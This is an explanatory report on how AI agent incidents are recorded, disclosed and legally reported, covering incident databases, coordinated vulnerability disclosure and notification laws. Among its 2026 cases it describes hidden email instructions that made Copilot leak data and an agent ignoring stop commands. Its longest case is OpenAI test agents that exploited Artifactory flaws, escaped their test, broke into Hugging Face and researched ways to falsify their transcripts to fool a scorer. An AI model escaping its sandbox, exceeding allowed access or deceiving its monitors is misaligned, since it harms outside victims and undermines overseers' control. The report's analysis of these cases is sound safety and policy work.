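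Public information is often insufficient to explain why an AI system failed. In EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the problem, but the public notices left out details of how Copilot had processed the email. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from its user's requests, or followed them despite making that distinction. Without the logs, an outsider can't tell which failure occurred or judge whether the fix addresses it.

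### Scoring the two entries

The table applies the paper's main kinds of information to the OECD's entry on the Anthropic incidents and to Incident 1604.

| Information | OECD entry | Incident 1604 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions given to the agent | No | No |
| The model's written reasoning | No | No |
| The agent's actions | Partly: unauthorized access | Partly: the route out of the test and the systems reached |
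| Times and session identifiers | Partly: a range of months | Partly: dates |
| Exact model version | No | Partly: one of two models |
| System documentation | No | Partly: OpenAI's attached statements |
| Settings for reproducing the run | No | No |
| Tools and their access | No | Partly: the flawed software proxy |

Neither entry fully supplies any of the eight items, but Incident 1604 partly supplies five and the OECD's entry partly supplies two. The difference is mostly due to editing, because Anthropic's public reports contained enough to improve several rows of the OECD's entry. Incident 1604 also links to its sources, where a researcher can learn much more. However, editors cannot add transcripts that the companies have never published.

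### Patterns and precedents

The databases are useful for checking whether a similar incident has happened before. In one entry from February 2026, an agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta executive's emails despite commands to stop. In another, from May, an X user reportedly used a message in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens. A company whose agent fails in one of these ways can no longer easily argue that nobody could have expected it. This matters if responsibility depends on foreseeability, as Hu and colleagues propose and as California argues in its case against OpenAI.

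Researchers can also look for patterns across many entries. MIT uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's reports along five sets of categories. People do not routinely review the results, so a pilot described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with expert reviewers. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups the monitor's entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. These shares show how media attention shifts between risks, which may differ from how the risks themselves change.

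Broad incident categories can hide the causes that a safety engineer needs to know. Ezell and colleagues describe two accidents involving the same autonomous vehicle and similar injuries. One involved unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign, but a database might classify both as collisions.

### Why a count is not a rate

The number of entries about a company's agents depends on three things:

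entries = sessions × harms per session × share of harms that become public

Suppose two companies each run 10 million sessions. Company X's agents cause 50 harms and 80% of them become public, so X has 40 entries in an incident database. Company Y's agents cause 200 harms and 10% become public, so Y has 20. X looks twice as dangerous as Y, although its agents cause a quarter as many harms as Y's. Duplicate entries would distort the comparison further, and famous events are the most likely to have them.

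In at least one existing list, how much a company discloses affects how many of its incidents appear. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. METR included only incidents that a company had described in enough detail, and Anthropic had described more, so these counts don't show that Anthropic's agents cause seven times as many incidents as OpenAI's.

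Editors' choices also affect the totals. Atherton noticed reports of manipulated election videos in Kosovo and then searched for older cases there. As a result, at least 13 of the 148 entries from May to July mention Kosovo in their titles, which is more entries than the whole group on agents and cybersecurity contains. He tells readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often incidents occur.

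The maintainers acknowledge most of these limits. Atherton and McGregor warn against using counts to compare safety without a measure of exposure, and they expect harms inside private organizations to be underrepresented. The OECD says its monitor probably covers only a subset of incidents. When it described its methods, it was developing a form for direct submissions and planned to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. Those additions would reduce its dependence on news, but the monitor would still omit harms that no one has noticed or disclosed.

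An entry in an incident database does not prove who was responsible. The AI Incident Database records allegations without ruling on them, and the OECD does not independently verify the articles it uses. Incident 1604 has 12 reports attached, but the news articles among them rely heavily on what OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed, so the reports are not 12 independent confirmations.

A more recent entry leaves open which models were involved. In October 2026, agents run by the testing firm Trajectory Labs attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organization, and impersonated staff. Trajectory identified the agents as publicly available frontier models, but Epoch had not verified which ones, so its report names no model or developer. The operator is known, but leaving the model and developer fields blank is better than guessing.

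### Confidential reporting on the aviation model

Companies have reasons not to publish their failures. Safety data can also be evidence in a product liability case, according to slides about the AI Incident Database on NIST's website, so an honest report that helps other companies avoid an accident might also help a plaintiff sue the company that wrote it. McGregor, who launched the database, wants governments to collect safety statistics. He argues in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that without them, the public will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one.

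Aviation has a partial solution. In the United States, pilots can report their mistakes to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA cannot punish anyone and protects the reporter's identity, and a pilot who files promptly gets limited immunity for an inadvertent violation. A pilot writing in CircleID says these protections make him willing to report. According to the web-agent company TinyFish, the system has received more than a million reports without a breach of any reporter's identity.

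The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub based partly on this system. The hub's forms would leave room for as much information as possible but require very little, and contributors could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that databases without legal guarantees of confidentiality mostly collect incidents that have already attracted media attention.

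A confidential reporting system could collect the near misses that companies now keep to themselves. If OpenAI had filed a report after its staff noticed the agents' scanning on June 27, other developers might have checked their own tests before the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's public disclosure in July.

Copying only the form of the aviation system would probably not be enough. More than 120 organizations support a newer proposal called SAFE, under which operators would preserve evidence, notify affected parties and publish findings without names. According to TinyFish, SAFE covers nine kinds of evidence, including prompts, tool calls, agent identities and permissions. But TinyFish objects that SAFE offers neither immunity nor a neutral organization to hold the data. A company would assemble a detailed record of its own failure, with little protection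 if a regulator or a victim's lawyer obtained it.

Immunity could also leave victims uncompensated if it covered lawsuits as well as official penalties, and careless operators might use it to escape penalties. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examined nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats anonymity, enforcement and what happens after a report as separate design choices. A reporting system for AI incidents could therefore protect those who promptly report near misses and honest mistakes without protecting deliberate attackers or operators that conceal harm.

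Aviation's model of anonymous reporting also fits cross-organization harms less well than it fits a pilot's mistake. Other pilots can learn from an anonymous report without knowing which aircraft was involved. Other developers would learn something from an anonymous report that an agent had stolen a company's passwords, but the company would still need to know that its passwords had been stolen.

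## Vulnerability disclosure as a template for reporting agent harms

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a well-established practice in software security, someone who finds a weakness reports it privately to whoever can fix it and publishes it only after a fix or an agreed delay. Researchers and companies have proposed using it for AI systems too. It works well for flaws that agents find in software, but it leaves out much of what an organization harmed by an agent needs to know.

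### How coordinated disclosure works

Suppose a researcher discovers that the software behind firm B's shop lets a single visitor exhaust the server. Company M makes the software, and thousands of other shops use it. The process would usually go like this:

1. **Finding.** The researcher checks the weakness on a test copy, without touching a real shop.
2. **Private report.** The researcher sends M's security team the affected version and the steps that cause the failure.
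3. **Confirmation.** M follows the steps, sees the same failure and judges how serious it is.
4. **Fix.** M changes the software and checks that the failure no longer happens.
5. **Agreed delay.** Both sides keep the flaw secret while M finishes the fix and, in some cases, while shops install it.
6. **Publication.** M releases an advisory, a notice that lists the affected versions and the version to install.
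7. **Catalogue number.** The flaw receives an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that MITRE launched in 1999. M or another approved organization often reserves the number before publication.

The number gives everyone the same name for the same flaw, so B can look it up and security software can check for it. AI incidents have no equivalent number, which is one reason the OECD's monitor could end up with ten entries on one intrusion.

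The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 describes how companies should receive vulnerability reports and publish advisories. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University publishes a guide to disclosure for everyone involved, and acts as a go-between when a company doesn't answer or a flaw affects many companies.

Deadlines for publishing a flaw vary. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, allows 90 days, but only 7 if attackers are already using the flaw. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) sets no default deadline for flaws OpenAI finds in other people's products, though the company reserves the right to publish. A deadline makes it harder for a company to ignore a report, but publishing before a fix exists leaves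 users open to attack.

Researchers who probe a product may break its terms of use or a computer crime law. Many companies therefore offer a safe harbor, a promise not to sue people who search for flaws in good faith and follow the company's rules.

### OpenAI's reports to JFrog

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the JFrog program that supplied them with software packages, and used it to gain administrator access to OpenAI's copy. OpenAI's staff discovered this on July 5. They blocked the vulnerable functions on their copy and reported the flaw to JFrog on July 6, two weeks before they linked their agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face.

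JFrog can assign CVE numbers, and CVE-2026-65616 is the entry in its list of advisories that fits OpenAI's description of the flaw. JFrog reserved the number on July 22 and published the entry on July 27, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65616* (2026). Publication came 21 days after OpenAI's report, well within the usual deadlines.

By then OpenAI had reported other flaws. In the notes for that day's release, Willison (2026) counted eight flaws that JFrog credited to OpenAI staff. *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (JFrog, 2026) reports that JFrog had already protected the customers whose copies it hosts and had told those who run their own copies to upgrade.

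The process worked as a way to repair software. Artifactory customers could learn from the CVE entry which versions were unsafe, how serious the flaw was (8.8 out of 10) and which version fixed it. But the entry lists the flaw's exploitation status as "none". If this is the flaw OpenAI described, agents had been using the access it gave them since June 26. The status dates from July 27, a month before OpenAI published its technical report, so whoever set it may not have known about the agents.

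The catalogue also contains little information about how AI was involved. MITRE's *CVE-2026-65921*, the record of another Artifactory flaw, credits an OpenAI employee as the finder and lists the means of discovery as "unknown". Crediting the person who reported the flaw is reasonable, but the record doesn't help anyone trying to count the flaws that agents have discovered.

### Why nobody warned Hugging Face

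OpenAI sent its July 6 report to JFrog, which could repair Artifactory and had to protect Artifactory's customers. JFrog would have notified Hugging Face only if it was one of those customers, and would have advised it to upgrade without mentioning agents that were looking for a way out of a test.

OpenAI had some reason for concern about outsiders. An internal team had seen forbidden internet access in May, and the company's responders had established on June 27 that agents were using Artifactory to reach other systems. But coordinated disclosure only requires the person reporting a flaw to identify the software that contains it, not to say who has already used the flaw or whom that attacker might reach next.

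The repair didn't contain the agents either, because it closed one route while they were still looking for others. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and just after midnight UTC on July 8 the agents reached the internet through a separate flaw in Artifactory.

OpenAI did not know of any outside victim on July 6, so it could not have sent an ordinary breach notice. It could have warned the websites its agents were most likely to visit, though Hugging Face is much easier to pick out in hindsight. Choosing the websites at the time would have required someone to read what the agents were looking for, and OpenAI's leaders had not yet recognized the importance of the message board.

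OpenAI has since begun adding a protocol for misaligned models to its incident response plan. Among other things, the protocol will specify who decides on "coordinating affected-party notifications where appropriate". That would fill part of the gap, depending on when OpenAI considers notification appropriate.

### Flaw reports for AI systems

In 2025, before any of these intrusions, Shayne Longpre and co-authors proposed in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* a system for disclosing flaws that outsiders find in AI models and products, such as racial bias in medical imaging. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), people who found flaws at the time usually either emailed the developer and heard nothing more or posted the flaw on social media to shame the developer, and neither ensured a fix.

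The paper has three proposals:

- **Standard flaw reports.** A common form would help developers reproduce flaws and decide which to handle first. Researchers would also follow rules, such as doing no harm to users and protecting their privacy.
- **Protected research.** Developers would promise not to sue good-faith researchers or ban their accounts.
- **A Disclosure Coordination Center.** This clearinghouse would pass a report to every developer whose systems might share the flaw, and would track what they did about it. Models with similar training data or designs often have the same flaws.

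The first proposal has made the most progress. Researchers from universities, companies and nonprofits have built FLARE-AI, a website where anyone can report an AI flaw, vulnerability or incident. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the site makes each report machine-readable and can send it to developers, platforms that host models, government agencies and incident databases.

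FLARE-AI also provides part of the third proposal. It connects to VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to coordinate reports about ordinary software. CERT/CC's experts can review an AI flaw, contact the affected companies and issue a CVE number. Without this coordination, the finder has had to file the same report separately with every developer, according to MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Carnegie Mellon University's announcement gives no figures on how many reports have gone through the system or led to fixes.

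Progress in protecting researchers depends on individual companies. HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people for finding flaws, introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith research and to relax some of their terms of use, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Each company's promise covers only systems it owns or controls. If HubSpot adopted the safe harbor and OpenAI did not, for example, a researcher who tested a HubSpot agent built on an OpenAI model might still violate OpenAI's terms.

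*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 44% of vendors' policies didn't discuss AI. Another 39% of vendors either dismissed reports about AI or had no way to receive them. The paper also found that vendors and researchers concentrate on technical vulnerabilities, while most real incidents involve unsafe content. A company could therefore have a good disclosure policy and still reject a complaint about an agent that harasses people.

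*Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2026) examined which AI problems vendors' policies accept and which they exclude. The quotation in the title describes a problem for any such policy. If a risk is inherent in a feature, the vendor may not regard it as a flaw, and then nobody is obliged to fix it.

### From software flaws to agent harms

The table shows what each step of coordinated disclosure would become if an agent had harmed someone.

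| Step | Software flaw | Harm by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | A researcher or the maker discovers a weakness | A victim sees damage, or an operator or provider finds the act in a log |
| Private report | To the software's maker | To the operator or provider, who can stop the agent, and to every affected organization |
| Confirmation | The maker reproduces the failure | The parties match their logs, then rerun the agent to see how often it repeats the act |
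| Fix | A patch | Stopping the agent, cancelling stolen credentials, changing settings, perhaps retraining the model |
| Agreed delay | Until users can install the patch | None for affected organizations, but possibly some for technical details |
| Publication | An advisory for the product's users | An incident report for other operators and developers |
| Catalogue number | One CVE number for each flaw | No common equivalent |

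Some agent harms involve an ordinary software flaw that the existing vulnerability disclosure process can handle unchanged. Suppose firm A bought its price-checking software from a supplier whose default settings allowed unlimited retries. The supplier's other customers need an advisory and a better default, whatever model they use. But B wouldn't learn from the advisory who had taken its shop offline, and the advisory wouldn't help if the flood of requests had come from the model's own behavior instead of the retry setting.

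The rest of the analogy depends on five assumptions about software flaws that may not hold for agents.

### The harm may already have happened

Secrecy during the agreed delay protects people who have not yet been harmed. If an agent has already stolen a company's passwords, waiting 45 days to tell the company would be unreasonable, because it would give anyone who holds the passwords more time to use them. On July 20, within hours of finding stolen Hugging Face credentials, OpenAI asked the company to cancel them.

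Supporters of the template can reply that it already treats active attacks differently, as Project Zero's seven-day deadline shows. A system for agents could go further and separate the notice to victims from the report to the public. The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) does this. Under its draft rules, as reported in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), a member would:

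- notify affected organizations as soon as possible
- send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days
- publish a preliminary account within 30 days, when appropriate
- report on its repairs within 90 days

Cybersecurity Dive adds that members would have 72 hours to notify customers. The draft was a response to incidents like Anthropic's, in which Claude mistook real companies for part of an exercise. Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," so such a mistake would not excuse a member from reporting.

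This works well when someone knows who the victim is, but it is less useful for warning of harm in advance. SAFE also covers certain near misses, which might have included the agents' takeover of Artifactory. A report on the takeover would have been due by about July 10, leaving SAFE's staff one day to understand it, guess where the agents were going and warn Hugging Face before the agents broke into its production systems. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents SAFE mainly as a way to learn from past failures, and SAFE would probably be better at that.

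### The behavior may not recur on demand

M can confirm the flaw in its shop software by following the researcher's steps, because the same steps normally produce the same failure. An agent may act differently each time. Suppose it attacks a real website in 1% of runs that begin from a certain situation. The chance of seeing the attack at least once in n runs is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If an agent's harmful behavior occurs in 1% of runs, a developer who tries 20 times has only an 18% chance of seeing it, and might close the report as impossible to reproduce. A 95% chance requires about 300 runs. These odds also assume that the developer can recreate the original situation, but the person reporting the harm may not know what the agent had read or done beforehand.

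Software engineers also deal with intermittent faults, such as those that appear only when two events happen at the same moment. They rely on logs and repeated tests. A report about an agent could likewise give the number of attempts and failures, instead of claiming that certain steps always cause the problem.

Confirming that an agent did something is different from predicting whether it will do it again. Matching the victim's log with the provider's can prove what the agent did, while rerunning the agent helps predict whether it will repeat the behavior. A provider should act on proof from the logs without waiting for the results of a rerun. Otherwise, the rarest behavior would be the hardest to get a provider to stop, even if it had done the most damage.

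### Retraining is not a patch

Developers can rarely promise that a retrained model is free of a reported behavior. Retraining changes how likely the model is to do something, so the behavior may remain at a lower rate or a new problem may appear elsewhere. A software patch changes particular lines of code, which lets the advisory name the first safe version.

Supporters can answer that companies often contain a vulnerability before they patch it. OpenAI blocked the vulnerable functions of Artifactory before it had JFrog's fix. Similarly, an operator can limit an agent's retries, remove a tool or close a network connection the same day, without changing the model.

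OpenAI's experiments after the intrusion support this reply. The company built a test to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary results, giving the model the instructions and software of OpenAI's commercial coding agent, without retraining it, could reduce the rate to less than 1% of what it was with the simpler research setup. But the rate was not necessarily zero. If an agent misbehaved in 5% of runs before the change and the rate fell a hundredfold, 100,000 runs would still produce about 50 cases.

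Even a rare failure will happen often if enough people use the model. An advisory about a model's conduct should therefore give the failure rate before and after the change and describe how the developer measured it. Calling the failure "fixed" would be misleading, because the change may only make it rarer. Operators could also use these rates to decide whether an agent is safe enough for its purpose, which matters more for an agent with payroll access than for one that summarizes recipes.

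### Several firms may need to know

On July 6, OpenAI knew to contact JFrog because JFrog makes Artifactory. Hugging Face did not know whom to contact when it discovered the intrusion. A harmed company may need to reach an operator, a provider, a developer and the maker of the agent's software, and it may not know who any of them are. If the same agent has harmed others, they need to know too.

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, when many products contain the same flawed component, CERT/CC can bring their makers together and set a common publication date. A coordinator can also check whether a flaw reported to one vendor affects others. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, who advised the FLARE-AI project, points out that people who report AI flaws often contact a single vendor without checking others.

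However, CERT/CC starts with a product and finds the companies that make or use it, whereas a victim of an agent starts with damage from an unknown source. CERT/CC could forward the victim's evidence to every large provider, but each would have to search its logs, and the evidence might expose the victim's secrets. The coordinator therefore needs to trace the agent, whether through an identifier, a matching log entry or a canary, to know whom to bring together for disclosure.

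Each additional recipient also raises the chance of a leak, so it would help to send each party only what it needs instead of the victim's full log. The provider needs the times and some distinctive text, the operator needs to know what to switch off, and other victims need to know which of their credentials are unsafe.

### Publication may help imitators

Attackers can exploit a published flaw within days. On August 28, JFrog released a fix for another critical flaw in Artifactory, one with no known connection to OpenAI's agents. Attackers were exploiting the flaw by September 1, and the US government's cybersecurity agency added it to its list of exploited flaws the next day, according to The Stack. Attackers can compare the repaired software with the old version to see what changed, so even a vague advisory helps them find the flaw.

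JFrog has since become more secretive. Customers who run their own copies must now log in to get new releases. When JFrog fixed several severe flaws on October 26, it withheld the details and CVE numbers to protect people who hadn't upgraded, according to its *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*.

Agents can also copy published attacks. On July 19, OpenAI's agents noticed that a machine they were running on had a publicly known flaw, downloaded published attack code for it and adapted the code to take over the machine. A published method for making an agent misbehave might spread even more easily, because it could be ordinary text that works on several companies' models, with no patch to install.

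The argument for publication is that secrecy can also harm people. Customers who don't hear about a flaw have less reason to upgrade, and an attacker may discover it anyway. Investigators also need details, such as the server name and the account that helped link the Hugging Face and OpenAI cases.

Publishing in stages would avoid much of the conflict. A company can first announce that an agent escaped, when it escaped, and what kinds of systems it attacked, without explaining its methods. It can publish the technical details once others have had time to protect themselves. In many accidents, few details need to be kept secret. Sending a shop too many requests takes no special knowledge, so A and B could publish an account of the flood as soon as it ended.

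### The strain of AI-found flaws in 2026

Any new reporting system would compete for the attention of people who already have too many reports. NIST's backlog of CVE entries grew in 2025 even though the agency added detail to nearly 42,000 of them, and Chocron and colleagues note that NIST had to start choosing entries by risk.

The number of flaws a single company discloses can rise suddenly. JFrog's own list has nine entries published from January 2024 to mid-July 2026, and then 43 published between July 27 and August 28. The list doesn't show how many of these flaws were found by AI, but the increase began three weeks after OpenAI's first report. Some of the increase may also have come from people looking more closely at Artifactory once it was in the news.

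Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and a convincing report that a program writes in minutes can take them hours to check. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that many maintainers already have more reports to sort through in the same limited time. In a project with the security firm Trail of Bits, OpenAI has human experts review the findings first and help write the patches. This moves some of the work from maintainers to those who send the reports, who are better able to pay for it.

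The companies in the Artifactory case disagree about deadlines. JFrog argues that a vendor who leaves a reported flaw unrepaired for weeks helps attackers, because AI lets them find and combine flaws quickly. OpenAI says it keeps its deadlines open-ended because its models will find more bugs, and more complicated ones, that take longer to repair well. Each is partly right. A short deadline is fair for a large vendor such as JFrog, but for an unpaid maintainer with fifty reports, it would mostly mean that flaws were published before anyone had repaired them.

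Reports of agent harms should have a separate queue from vulnerability reports. A maintainer can leave an unexploited flaw unpatched for a month at some risk, but a company whose passwords an agent has stolen needs to cancel them the same day.

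## Duties to notify and channels between organizations

An organization that learns its agent has harmed an outsider might have to tell a government, the affected organization or the public. Most of the relevant laws require only a report to a government. They usually let the developer decide whether to tell the victim, even though the victim may need to limit the damage, for example by canceling compromised passwords.

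### What each law requires

California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws on incidents involving "frontier models", which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of California's law, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury
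- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception

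The amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, use the same list.

The EU's AI Act has two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, and Article 55 covers general-purpose models powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds deadlines to Article 55. In both cases, a "serious incident" means death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

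The remaining two laws in the table cover security incidents whether or not AI was involved. The GDPR is the EU's data protection law. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) is a US law that will require companies in 16 sectors, such as energy and health care, to report incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

| Law | Trigger | Who reports | Recipient | Deadline | In effect |
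|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Developer of a frontier model | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | The same | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determining, or reasonably believing, that an incident occurred; same 24-hour rule | January 1, 2027 |
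| Illinois SB 315 | The same | The same | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours from reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Provider of the system | National market surveillance authority | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | With the postponed high-risk rules: December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
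| EU AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Developer of the model | The EU's AI Office | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days by type of harm, and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | August 2, 2025; penalties from August 2, 2026 |
| GDPR | Breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Organization responsible for the data | Data protection authority; also the people concerned, if the risk to them is high | 72 hours from awareness; people without undue delay | May 25, 2018 |
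| US CIRCIA | Substantial cyber incident or ransom payment | Critical infrastructure company | CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Awaiting a final rule as of September 2026 |

New York delayed enforcement of the RAISE Act until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. CIRCIA's duties depend on a final rule that CISA has repeatedly postponed. JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data* reports that the expected date had slipped from October 2025 to May 2026. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) then gave a September target, but that month Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) still described the rule as forthcoming. The final version could change which companies have to report.

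None of the AI laws requires developers to publish individual incidents. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public can't obtain California's incident reports through records requests, and that companies may redact what they consider trade secrets even from the versions lawmakers receive. The state will instead publish anonymous, combined information once a year, with the first report due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's reports start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Companies listed on a US stock exchange must tell investors about material cybersecurity incidents within four business days of judging them material, but that rule covers only incidents involving their own systems.

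### Would these laws have covered the 2026 intrusions?

The table applies each law to the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as if all the laws were in effect, although some are not yet.

| Law | Does it cover an unreleased model under test? | When would the clock have started? | Must anyone tell the victim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Yes, if its training used enough computing power | OpenAI: by July 20, if the incident qualified. Anthropic: probably never | No |
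| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | Never | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and code | Uncertain; it does cover models on the EU market | OpenAI: by July 20 for GPT-5.6 Sol, if the harm was serious enough. Anthropic: from July 24 for any model on the EU market, on the same condition | No |
| GDPR | The model doesn't matter, only the data | When the victim learned of a breach: by July 13 for Hugging Face, about July 27 for the first organizations Anthropic notified | Only if the reporting company was handling data for the victim |
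| US CIRCIA | The model doesn't matter, only the victim's sector | As for the GDPR, once the victim reasonably believed it had a serious incident | No, because the victim makes the report |

The state laws apply to unreleased models because they define a frontier model by its training. California's reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use of a model. But a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations falls outside the laws however capable it is, and California only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below that threshold. Outsiders usually can't check how many operations a developer used.

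The incidents would more likely have fallen outside the laws because the harm was too small. Nobody died or was injured, and nothing public suggests damage near $1 billion. The only category that might fit is deception of the developer. Anthropic found that Claude had not tried to conceal its actions, so Anthropic's incidents almost certainly don't qualify.

OpenAI's case is less clear. Its agents researched ways to falsify their transcripts, and some seem to have tried. ExploitGym was meant to test hacking, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably wouldn't apply. But the agents were mainly trying to fool a scoring program, and OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers. A lawyer could argue either way about whether that counts as subverting the developer's monitoring. Because California's reports are confidential, the public record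 doesn't show whether OpenAI filed one.

The deadlines also depend on which date counts as the discovery. If OpenAI discovered a reportable incident on July 20, when it matched its records with Hugging Face's, its report was due in California by August 4. If it discovered the incident on June 27, when its staff found agents using Artifactory to reach other systems, the California report was due by July 12. New York's 72 hours would then have ended on June 30, eight days before the agents reached the internet again. But OpenAI's staff thought in June that the test didn't need to stop, so they were unlikely to see what they had found as a sign of catastrophic risk.

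An early report to California might not have helped Hugging Face. The law lets the state pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies, but it does not list affected organizations as recipients. A victim can file its own report, but the state only has to review reports from developers. A victim would also have to explain why the event qualifies, which is hard without knowing which model was involved.

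The AI Act excludes research and testing before a model is on the market, so Article 73 wouldn't have applied to an internal test. Article 55 and the code are harder to interpret, because signatories to the code agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, but OpenAI never meant to sell its research model. If the harm was serious enough, OpenAI would therefore have had a clearer duty to report GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller part in the attack than the research model's larger part.

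### Who must tell the affected organization

The GDPR and CIRCIA require the victim to report, and the reporting period usually starts only when the victim knows what has happened. In the Anthropic cases, the organizations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing for months. If any of the stolen rows were personal data covered by the GDPR, the victim's 72-hour reporting period would have begun around the time of Anthropic's call, which no law in the table required Anthropic to make.

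A few laws require one organization to notify another, but only if the two already have a business relationship. Under the GDPR, a company that stores or processes data for others must notify them of a breach without undue delay. AEPD's *Notificaciones de Brechas de Datos Personales* (2026) emphasizes this duty because a single incident at such a company can cause breaches at many of its customers. Article 26 of the AI Act will require the operator of a high-risk system to report a serious incident first to the system's provider and then to the authorities. Neither duty covers an unrelated organization that an agent attacks.

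Contracts have the same limit. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether their agreements with model providers, testing firms and hosting platforms require notice of incidents that begin with the vendor and reach the customer. Irregular's contract with Anthropic could contain such a clause, but the clause would be unusual if it protected a company that neither had dealt with. A court might decide that ordinary negligence law required a warning, but the victim could sue only after learning of the harm.

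Lowenstein Sandler also points out that the party responsible for the harm may hold the main records and have no reason to examine them. A duty to notify victims would therefore work best with a duty to examine those records, since a developer could otherwise comply by never searching its transcripts.

### The breach reported in Spain

On September 14, 2026, Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) announced that an organization had for the first time reported a breach in which an AI agent attacked its systems and reached personal data. According to the AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, the agent searched generic files for weaknesses and logged in. It then looked for flaws in the application without further direction, found one, and was able to change personal data and access invoices.

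*Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) describes a breach that the affected organization reported to the agency, which had not yet analyzed the report. The agency did not name the organization, the operator, or the model, which it described only as a well-known one. It said that the use of a particular model doesn't mean its provider was compromised or built the model for malicious purposes.

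The public record therefore supports only one of the six findings, that an agent carried out the attack, and the evidence for it is the victim's own account. The agency doesn't explain how the organization knew which model the agent used. A victim usually can't tell from its own traces, so the attacker may have left files behind, a provider may have helped, or the organization may have guessed. The GDPR requires a notification to describe the breach, its likely consequences and the response, but not to identify the attacker, so the procedure might not have produced a better answer.

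Markovic (2026), in *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*, describes the agent as "acting on its own". The agency more cautiously says that a third party apparently used the agent to link the stages of an attack, which suggests a human attacker rather than an escaped agent like OpenAI's.

The agency says that one notification doesn't establish a trend, and it received 518 breach notifications in June 2026 alone (AEPD, *Informe brechas junio 2026*, 2026). Other victims may have reported agent attacks without realizing that an agent was involved. Still, the case shows that a regulator can learn of an agent incident through a victim-side law before anyone has identified the agent. That can't happen under the developer-side laws, because a developer can report only what it knows its model did.

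### Voluntary channels

When no law requires a warning, an organization can still use several existing channels.

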